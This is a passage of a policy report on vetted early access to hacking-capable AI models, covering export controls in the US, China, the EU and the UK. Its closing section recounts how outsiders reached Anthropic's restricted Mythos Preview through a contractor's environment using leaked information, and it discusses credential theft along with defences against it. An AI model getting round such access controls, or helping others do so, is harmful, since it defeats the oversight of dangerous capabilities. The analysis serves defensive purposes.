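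Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the announcement does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how closely Anthropic looks at a candidate's owners, its business in China, the nationality of its staff or its contractors. All four could matter, because an owner may be able to demand access, and a government can put pressure on a company that needs its permission to trade. Foreign employees could need a licence if the Commerce Department is right that access counts as a release. A contractor may use the same laptop for several clients. A candidate's purpose is easier to judge, because an organisation that maintains a program has an obvious reason to scan it.

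The second group came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and much of western Europe. It also includes India and Switzerland, although the AI Diffusion Rule had not counted either as a favoured destination.

### Fifty, 111 or 150 organisations

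Press reports give very different sizes for the group, partly because they count different things.

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. An administration official told Bloomberg on 29 April that the White House opposed this, as Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The expansion would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

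Besides their security concerns, officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. This second worry has little to do with export control. It is about giving the government priority when access to the model is scarce. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

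The White House's objection did not prevent a larger expansion. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, more than twice the number officials had opposed five weeks earlier. The additions would bring the total to about 200 (CTV News, *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*).

*South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays an account that White House officials gave anonymously to the Washington Post. They said Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, which the administration reviewed and approved. According to the officials, Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had access but did not name them for several days, and they began to consider export controls during that time.

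| When (2026) | Organisations | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 | First partners |
| Late April | About 70 | Additions the White House opposed |
| Some weeks before mid-June | 111 | List the administration reportedly approved |
| After that list | About 50 | Additions Anthropic reportedly disclosed late |
| 2 June | About 150 | New partners Anthropic announced, for a total of about 200 |

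The 111 and the later 50 add up to about 160, close to the 150 new partners that Anthropic announced. The most likely explanation is that both lists covered only new partners and left out the original 50. If the 111 had included the original group, the total after the late additions would have been about 160, well short of the 200 in the headline. This inference relies on rounded numbers because neither side has published the lists.

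A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked closely with the government on expanding access. This and the officials' complaint could both be true if Anthropic discussed the expansion in advance but was slow to send the final names.

### SK Telecom

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, was one of the late additions to Project Glasswing, joining in early June. It was still testing the model before deploying it, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which draws on reporting by Wired.

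The two sides disagree about whether the request came with a threat. In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party" had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic says the company revoked access without being threatened, and Wired's account supports this.

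The alleged ties are also in dispute. The officials did not name the carrier or give evidence in these reports. SK Telecom called the anonymous claims unconfirmed and said there was no basis for linking it to China, Asia Business Daily reports in *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Its rival KT said an internal review had found no problem. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from China's Huawei in its networks, said it had never applied for access.

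SK Telecom's filings show a small business in China, which earned roughly $1.9 million in 2024 and employed seven people. But the company has a longer history with China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese carrier. The two formed a joint venture called UNISK in 2004, and in 2006 SK Telecom bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which it converted into a stake of about 6.6 per cent. It sold that stake in 2009 but still listed an investment in UNISK, worth about $17 million, in its 2025 filing with the American securities regulator.

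These are commercial ties to a state-owned company, and the largest ended 17 years ago. They don't establish a direct tie to the Communist Party. Officials may have had intelligence they could not publish, but the allegation is unproven on the public record. The officials are not reported to have accused SK Telecom of misusing the model or passing access to anyone else.

Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose other companies have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same group, received access in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware reports a request to revoke only SK Telecom's access. A telephone carrier handles other people's communications, which might justify stricter treatment, but no official has publicly given that reason.

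SK Telecom and its parent are both Korean, so the carrier would have passed the headquarters test that BIS uses for advanced chips. The White House evidently cared about a partner's business dealings as well as its owners. A test of business dealings needs a threshold, because large companies commonly trade with China. If seven employees and $1.9 million are too much, a developer could reject most multinational telecom and hardware companies. If the problem is an old joint venture, a developer needs to know how far back to look.

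SK Telecom published its denials only after the press had reported the affair. Anthropic kept working with the carrier in other ways. It named SK Telecom among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June and signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry.

### The report that a Chinese group had reached Mythos

On 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's letter, Albergotti (2026) reported a more serious claim in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One unnamed person said the administration had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out.

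The suspicion remains unconfirmed. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the Fable 5 bypass and the export controls. Lutnick's letter also cited only a risk of diversion, although he would have had good reason to mention an actual diversion if he had known of one.

The report may be an imprecise account of the SK Telecom affair, which became public two days later, or it may describe a separate intrusion. An unauthorised group had already gained access to Mythos Preview in April, but Albergotti does not connect that incident to the one in the report. How a developer should respond depends on what happened, because closer study of a candidate's owners and business might have kept SK Telecom off the list but would not stop an intruder from using the account of a partner whose owners raise no concerns.

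### OpenAI's checks on applicants

OpenAI has a larger scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which organisations and individuals apply for access. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. The trade publication SecurityBrief US reports that it expanded to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks.

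OpenAI publishes its application form and terms for companies. An applicant identifies the organisation and a contact person, explains what it wants to do, and then goes through checks of identity and basic company information. OpenAI approves access only for defensive and authorised work, such as testing a system with its owner's permission. The company must tell OpenAI if its answers change materially, which would presumably include a change of owner.

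Only the customer's own personnel with a valid need may use the access. OpenAI approves particular accounts and keys, and the customer is responsible for everything anyone does with them. The customer may not share or resell access without written consent, and must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can demand more documents, add conditions or end access without a refund, at its sole discretion.

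Under the terms for government work, a contractor such as a defence company or security vendor may use this tier only to support the approved government task. It may not use the access to protect its own corporate network, build a commercial product or relay requests for a third party.

These terms are well suited to catching impostors and resellers. They have no explicit rule about the nationality of a customer's staff or about its parent company's business in China, so they would not have settled the argument over SK Telecom. OpenAI can still refuse or remove a customer for such reasons, but an applicant cannot learn from the terms what would disqualify it.

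### The first twenty users of GPT-5.6

OpenAI used a much smaller group for its next major model, GPT-5.6. It gave around 20 organisations access on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for a limited start, according to Quartz (2026).

Accounts differ on how much say the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Quartz reports that chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". If the memo is accurate, officials could veto each partner, a much greater power than being told who the partners were. The public could not judge the choices because, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose the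 partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). It had begun working with the administration on the model before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so fear of a similar letter was not its only motive. But Anthropic's models were still offline when Altman discussed OpenAI's model with Lutnick two days before the preview, so the request would have been hard to refuse.

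OpenAI objected publicly to making this the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners". The preview lasted 13 days, until GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. For a developer, a short preview with partners the government accepted was better than 18 days with no service.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic announced its larger Glasswing group. Section 3 of the order gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary procedure for new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

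A developer would first ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would then select those partners together.

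Under the order, the 30 days come before release to vetted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to vetted partners on 1 October and to everyone in December, government access could begin on 1 September, and officials would help decide who joins in October. The order doesn't set the length of time between the vetted release and the public launch.

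An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Secrecy makes the test harder to game and hides which abilities worry the government most. But it also means developers have to ask the government how the test applies, whereas they could apply the Diffusion Rule's computing threshold themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

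The order is even vaguer about partners. It says early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It does not mention ownership, nationality or business in China, does not explain what happens if the developer and the government disagree, and gives rejected organisations no way to appeal.

Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. However, the disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The order therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, if export law allowed it. The order also gives BIS no named role in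 choosing partners. Commerce takes part through its standards institute, NIST, so a developer could agree a list of partners under the order and still receive a letter from BIS.

The Congressional Research Service's overview *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

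### The unpublished framework

The White House presented the resulting framework to selected companies on 4 August. It did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September report on the framework's gaps. It had still not published the text on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings.

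According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models, although officials told companies that they might add them later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). During the government's 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who used it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

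The limits on employees would address a real weakness, because employees could leak a model too, not just outside partners. But Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that developers might have to restrict their own staff's use of a model while the government evaluates it. This would soon slow work at a company that relies on its newest model to write code.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. That lets them test the version partners will use, but if they find a serious problem, the developer has little time to deal with it before the planned launch.

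The framework has not made the choice of partners any clearer to outsiders. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear which organisations would qualify, or whether any foreign government could. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". That description is accurate if a developer believes that refusing will bring an export-control letter, as Kessler's July testimony implied.

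Few details about individual models are public. On 21 July, before the framework existed, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By early September, OpenAI had launched Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk level. Axios reported that companies were still asking then how to approach the government and who would have access to their models. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether officials designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long they tested it or whether they chose its first users.

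### How long the list should be

The security case for a short list is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each partner has a 1 per cent chance in a year of letting an outsider use its access, and that these chances are independent. With *n* partners, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each partner independently had a 1 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent with 20 partners, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. Vetting that halved each partner's risk would still leave a 63 per cent chance with 200. The numbers are invented, but they show why officials might object to the size of an expansion even when every proposed partner looks respectable. A short list also lets officials study each partner's owners and contractors properly.

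The provider can close the account once it notices a leak, so the harm depends heavily on how long it takes to notice. Leaving a defender off the list is also risky, because an attacker may find the flaws in its code first.

Allies bear much of that burden when the list is mainly American. Kwon (2026) reported for the Yonhap news agency, two days after the June letter, that it had stalled South Korean participation in Glasswing. The South Korean government was still trying to establish the facts and discussing a response among its ministries. In August, neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom would tell Axios about its prospects of early access. Complaints from abroad are understandable, because a foreign utility or hospital faces the same attackers as an American one but must wait for the US government to decide whether it may use the best tool for finding its weaknesses.

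Excluding allies can also leave Americans exposed. SK hynix and Samsung are among the largest suppliers of the chips in AI hardware, so a flaw in their products would reach American data centres. Suppliers like these have the strongest case for early access, because each flaw they fix protects many other organisations. Adding more organisations that only use the same software would help less. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

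These arguments support a small initial group that includes vendors from allied countries more strongly than they support a permanently short list. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. In June it predicted that many other developers would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Officials could not examine hundreds of thousands of applicants the way they reportedly examined OpenAI's first 20. A larger programme would need published rules on ownership and business ties that applicants could check themselves against, with individual review for doubtful cases.

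## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line

Under China's October 2026 draft, a foreigner's use of a restricted Chinese model through an API, website or app would not count as an export, but a company that installed the same model on servers abroad would be exporting it. American lawyers still argue about whether remote use is an export. The European Union and the United Kingdom have no export rule written for AI models. Their general definition of export is in some ways broader than the American one, but it has little effect on most models because neither control list has an entry for general-purpose model weights.

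### Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It contains a draft list of controlled technologies, which is not yet in force, and a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day. Some English reports did not clearly distinguish the two. The headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, presents the restrictions as already in place.

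The draft would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the catalogue as one of three main Chinese control lists, alongside two for dual-use items. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The commerce ministry explained during an earlier revision that companies can export unlisted technology freely but must register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

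Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. In a Q&A on the announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce cites AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code as an example of a technology it would prohibit. It would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, so a Chinese developer with a model like Mythos might need a licence to transfer that technology to foreign defenders.

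Some entries depend on a model's training data. China would prohibit exports of models trained on its "core data", the most sensitive class under its data security law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the next class down. According to *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, these controls apply to models of any size.

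Other entries cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. An agent technology would be restricted if, for example, it could choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 per cent accuracy. It would be prohibited if it performed at a high level and was built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

### Three tests for large models

Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a magazine article on the draft, sets out the tests for the core technology of large models. Meeting any one of them is enough:

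- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank in the top ten in the world.

The first number is the one BIS used in the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The second test can restrict models that come nowhere near it. Take a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses only 5 × 10¹⁰ of them for any one token, and suppose its developer trained it on 3 × 10¹³ tokens:

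6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

The ranking test is the most unusual. If a Shanghai developer's closed model fell below the other two thresholds but ranked ninth in the world, it would be restricted. If two American companies then launched better models, it would drop to eleventh and the developer could license it abroad without permission, even though the model itself had not changed.

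A model can also come under control without improving. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June, a ranking that counted only available models would have moved every model below them up by as many as two places. A US order could therefore have brought a Chinese model under Chinese export control. The Diffusion Rule's exemption also depended on rival models, but a better open model could only free other models from control.

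A ranking has one advantage: it keeps up with the field. Under a parameter threshold, a 2-trillion-parameter model would stay restricted long after better models overtook it, until officials changed the entry. The ministry promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue as the field develops.

But a company negotiating a contract would find the test hard to use. Rong's account does not specify which ranking to use, and different benchmarks rank models differently. Officials would also have to decide whether several versions of one model take up several places, and whether to use the rank on the day of signing or the day of delivery. If a licence takes months to negotiate, both parties may have to guess what rivals will launch in the meantime.

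Usage figures would be a poor way to identify the world's ten most capable models, because customers often choose a model because it is cheap. Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and had led the platform for 29 weeks, according to People's Daily's *Chinese Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026).

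### Access in China, servers abroad

China's Ministry of Commerce says the main question is whether restricted technology leaves the country. When a customer in Jakarta sends a prompt to a model in Hangzhou, the weights stay in Hangzhou. The ministry therefore does not apply its controls on exporting model technology to API calls, apps, web pages or software sold as an online service, even when the model behind them is restricted.

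Installing a restricted model on a server in Jakarta is an export because the technology leaves China. A provider may do this to give Indonesian customers faster replies, or because a customer insists on keeping its data in Indonesia. If the server belongs to the provider's own cloud, the ministry considers the risk easier to control and would allow an automatic licence or a similar shortcut. The provider must still go through the ministry before it moves the weights, but its customers' later use of the model through an API is not a further export.

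This is close to the distinction that BIS's older opinions on cloud computing suggest, and the opposite of the position the US Commerce Department took in its June letter to Anthropic. It also suits Chinese companies, which can keep earning money from foreign users while the government oversees the underlying technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China already used DeepSeek's models, so the rules did not open foreign markets to the company.

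The location of the weights does not explain the whole proposal. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, such as a small model that runs on a phone, even though that model's weights leave China. Officials may consider such models too weak to matter, but the ministry did not say how small a model has to be to qualify.

The ministry's answer about APIs also mentions only restricted models. A model trained on core data would be prohibited rather than restricted. The ministry did not say whether foreigners could use such a model through a website, so developers should not assume that they could.

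### Open weights and the registrations already made

Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so how the rules treat open weights matters a great deal to them. In July, the ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit foreigners' downloads of weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The October draft is milder and would leave technology that is already public, through open-source publication or academic papers, outside the controls. A company publishing a restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence or similar treatment, which the ministry says would let most exports go ahead as soon as the company reports them.

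First publication would therefore still be an export, at least for models that meet one of the tests. The company would have to notify officials before posting the weights, even if officials almost always approved. American law does not require this notice.

Rong applies these rules to existing models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would escape control, but ERNIE 5.0 would not, because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would meet the ranking test. Its developer has published the full weights under a permissive licence, but that would not exempt a later version whose weights DeepSeek did not release.

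The registration duty applies while the ministries finish the catalogue. Before exporting technology listed in the announcement, a company must register on the commerce ministry's online platform. The company decides for itself whether its technology is listed, and must also register exports it has begun but not completed. The duty covers transfers of ownership to someone abroad, permission to use Chinese technology abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands. The ministry can add other cases.

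The rule on foreign control addresses a situation like that of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion, but Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026. Rong considers the case an important reason for the new rules. A sale like that can take technology out of Chinese control even if no one transfers any files. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), says registration could affect investments and company takeovers as well as ordinary technology transfers.

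On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had completed the registration formalities and then gone ahead with open-source publication and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, but the Chinese account describes only registration, which informs the government of an export. A licence gives permission for one, and the licence requirement for these technologies was still a draft.

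MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open publication and licensing abroad, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026). The founder of an AI start-up told the news agency that smaller companies had previously been cautious abroad because they had to judge the limits for themselves. The two registrations suggest that the procedure can be quick. They are weaker evidence of how officials will treat a closed model that a company wants to install for a foreign customer, since both involved open models from well-known companies.

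Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty continues. Chinese companies kept publishing large models. On 21 November, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated the recent publication of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model by number of parameters. This coverage suggests that the government was not about to stop such publications.

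Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the Chinese approach with the American practice of sorting recipients by country. This somewhat overstates the difference, because China also promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. But China applies the same three tests to a model whatever country the customer is in.

### The European Union's wider definition of export

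The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, applies in all 27 member states, and national authorities issue the licences. The regulation's main list, Annex I, covers goods, software and technology that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups have agreed to control.

Article 2 counts sending software or technology electronically out of the EU as an export. It also counts "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to people or companies outside the EU. Suppose a firm in Munich puts a controlled drawing on its own server and gives the password to a customer in Brazil. On a natural reading, the firm has exported the drawing once the customer can open it, even if she never does. BIS would call this potential access and would not treat it as a release.

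The regulation does not settle whether a hosted model is "made available" to someone who can run it but cannot download it. A regulator could argue that it is, because the regulation does not mention downloading and most people want software in order to run it. The developer could answer that software is made available only if the customer can obtain the software itself, and that this customer obtains only answers. The developer's argument is stronger for technology than for software, because using a model reveals so little about its weights. A developer with a listed model would need to ask its national authority which reading applies.

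Few developers will need to ask, because Annex I does not list general-purpose model weights. It does include the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, which might cover a model specially designed for hacking. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must protect them against theft, among other duties. But the Act governs models on the EU market and does not require a licence to export them.

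The EU exempts software and technology "in the public domain" on much the same terms as the American exclusion for published material, so the exemption covers openly downloadable weights but not a hosted model's secret weights. An item under ordinary copyright can still qualify.

Article 4 contains catch-all rules for unlisted items. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence because an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. This notice resembles an is-informed letter. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. However, the regulation defines military end use mainly as building an item into military goods or using equipment to make or maintain them. A foreign intelligence service's use of a model to find software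 flaws would not clearly meet that definition.

Article 5 has a similar rule for cyber-surveillance items that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. It applies to items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it normally wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, but it might cover a version built to search intercepted messages.

The rules on technical assistance come closest to covering what a model does. The regulation defines this assistance to include advice, training and passing on working knowledge, even electronically. If a European provider knew that a foreign missile factory was using its model to get help with a listed machine tool, Article 8 could require a licence for that help, unless the information was already public. The rule depends on what the provider knows or what an authority has told it, so it gives no reason to require a licence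 for serving every foreign customer.

Member states can also keep national lists for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands has used this power for chip-making equipment and France for quantum computers. France could also list model weights without waiting for the other members. Authorities in other member states could then require a licence to export those weights from their own territory, but they would have to inform the exporter. No member state is known to have listed the weights of a general-purpose model.

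### Britain's guidance on cloud storage

Great Britain kept an earlier version of the EU regulation after Brexit, including the wording on making software and technology available electronically. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The Export Control Order 2008 adds British controls and covers transfers by e-mail, telephone and other electronic means.

The UK government's Export Control Joint Unit says in its guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* that, for cloud storage, the locations of the sender and the intended recipient broadly matter more than the location of the server. A company in Bristol can keep a controlled drawing on a server in another country without exporting it there, provided it secures the file so that only people in Britain can read it. If the company lets a customer in Brazil open the drawing, it has made a transfer to Brazil, even if the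 server is in Bristol.

This approach works well for a backup of encrypted weights, which nobody abroad can use, but less well for a running model. The server usually has to decrypt the weights to answer prompts, and data centre staff may then be able to access them. The guidance was also written for files that people open and read, and it does not directly address whether a customer who sees only a model's answers has received the model.

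As in the EU, the question rarely arises, because the British control lists have no entry for general-purpose weights. In 2024 the government added national controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology, but not on AI models. The UK's military end-use rule is broader than the EU's. Since 2022 the government has been able to require a licence for unlisted items that may go to the armed forces, police or intelligence services of embargoed countries, which for this purpose include China, but it must inform the exporter first.

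Britain could also restrict deals over model weights under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review deals that give someone the right to use valuable information, including software and algorithms. Ministers used the Act in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing computer-vision technology to a Chinese company. A licence to run a private copy of a frontier model could face the same review, even if export law did not require permission.

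### A bank in São Paulo

Suppose a developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A bank in São Paulo passes the developer's vetting and uses the model through an API to look for flaws in its payment software. Six months later, the bank asks for a private copy in its own data centre, so that its code never leaves the building.

The table shows the position if the developer is in each place, assuming that no catch-all rule applies.

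| Developer's location | Are the weights listed? | Hosted access | Private copy at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, under current rules | Only in the draft | Not an export of the model | An export that the developer must register |
| China, under the draft | Yes, as restricted technology | Not an export of the model | An export that needs a licence |
| European Union | No | Unclear whether it is an export, but no licence needed | An export, but no licence needed |
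| United Kingdom | No | Unclear whether it is an export, but no licence needed | An export, but no licence needed; ministers may be able to review the deal |
| United States | No | Probably not an export of the model | An export, but usually no licence needed |

Of these regimes, only the Chinese draft would have officials routinely examine the private copy before delivery. The developer could instead run the model in its own cloud in Brazil and ask for easier treatment. This arrangement might also satisfy a bank that only wanted its data kept in the country. Under the other regimes, the developer would usually decide whether to hand over the weights. But an American developer that had received a letter like Anthropic's in June would need a licence for both the API and the copy.

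The rules also differ once the copy has arrived. The EAR still apply to American weights abroad, so if the bank copied them to a branch in another country, that would be a reexport, and some destinations or users could require a licence. EU and British rules mainly control the item's departure. If unlisted weights left without a licence, the bank would have no licence conditions to follow, and the developer would have to rely on its contract.

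## How access escapes from vetted partners, and who is liable

When a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, a vetted partner has no copy to leak, but outsiders can still reach the model through the partner's access. An outsider with a partner's login can ask the model the same questions as the partner's engineers, and the provider may not notice for weeks. In April 2026, outsiders used Anthropic's most tightly restricted model for at least two weeks through a contractor's systems.

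### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to the partners in Project Glasswing because the model was so good at hacking. A handful of outsiders started using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the outsiders belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members collect information about unreleased models. The outsiders gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

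*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access through that job. The group then guessed where the model was located, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

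Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that vendor. It did not say who the outsiders were or how they got in.

The access lasted at least 14 days, but no end date is public. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. In late April, VKTR, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off. Nothing Anthropic has said suggests that it knew about the group before the press did, though it may have.

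The group apparently did no harm, though the evidence is weak because it comes from the group or people close to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats the unnamed person's statement that the members avoided cybersecurity work, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* says they built simple websites. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

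David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This was a guess, and nobody has produced evidence that China got in. But he had reason to worry, because the incident became public only after someone talked to a reporter, and a foreign intelligence service would not do that.

The outsiders reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and the reports contain no accusation against a Glasswing partner. The Commerce Department had not yet required a licence for access to any of Anthropic's models, so the incident did not raise the licensing problem that arose in June.

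### Shared and stolen credentials

Access escapes most simply when two people use one password or API key. An ordinary API key is a long string of characters, and the provider's server accepts it from anyone who sends it. An engineer might paste her key into a message to a colleague, or leave it in code that her company later posts online. Keys can also be stolen. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse Anthropic saw in 2026 involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

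A provider can bind each credential to a person and a device. For example, an engineer's laptop stores a secret key in a security chip that never releases it. When she connects, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. Someone who copies her API key but does not have the laptop cannot connect. The main drawback is that this complicates automation. Partners scan large amounts of code with programs that run overnight on rented machines, with no employee present to log in. The provider must also issue credentials to those machines, which dozens of employees may be able to control.

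A network allow-list makes the server refuse requests from any internet address outside the partner's network. This stops a thief who uses a stolen key at home, but it also stops the partner's staff from working at home unless they connect through the office first. It does not stop someone who is already inside an approved network. If the April group sent its requests from the vendor's environment, they may have come from an address that Anthropic expected.

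Limits on each user make an extra person easier to spot. Suppose a partner's 50 engineers share one key and together send 8,000 requests a day. An outsider who sends another 200 raises the total by only 2.5 per cent, which looks like normal variation. If each engineer instead has a separate account and sends about 160 requests, the same outsider more than doubles the traffic on the account he borrows. However, a strict limit could also block an engineer who needs several times her usual number of requests during a real emergency.

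Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from leaks that nobody notices. A copied credential that expires after an hour gives a thief one hour of access, compared with the two weeks before Bloomberg's story. But expiry doesn't stop a thief who can keep renewing the credential from inside the partner's network, so the provider also needs to be able to cancel every credential connected with a person, device or supplier at once. Quick revocation is easy to build, but a false alarm could cut off a hospital's access to the model halfway through repairing a serious flaw.

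### Contractors and resellers

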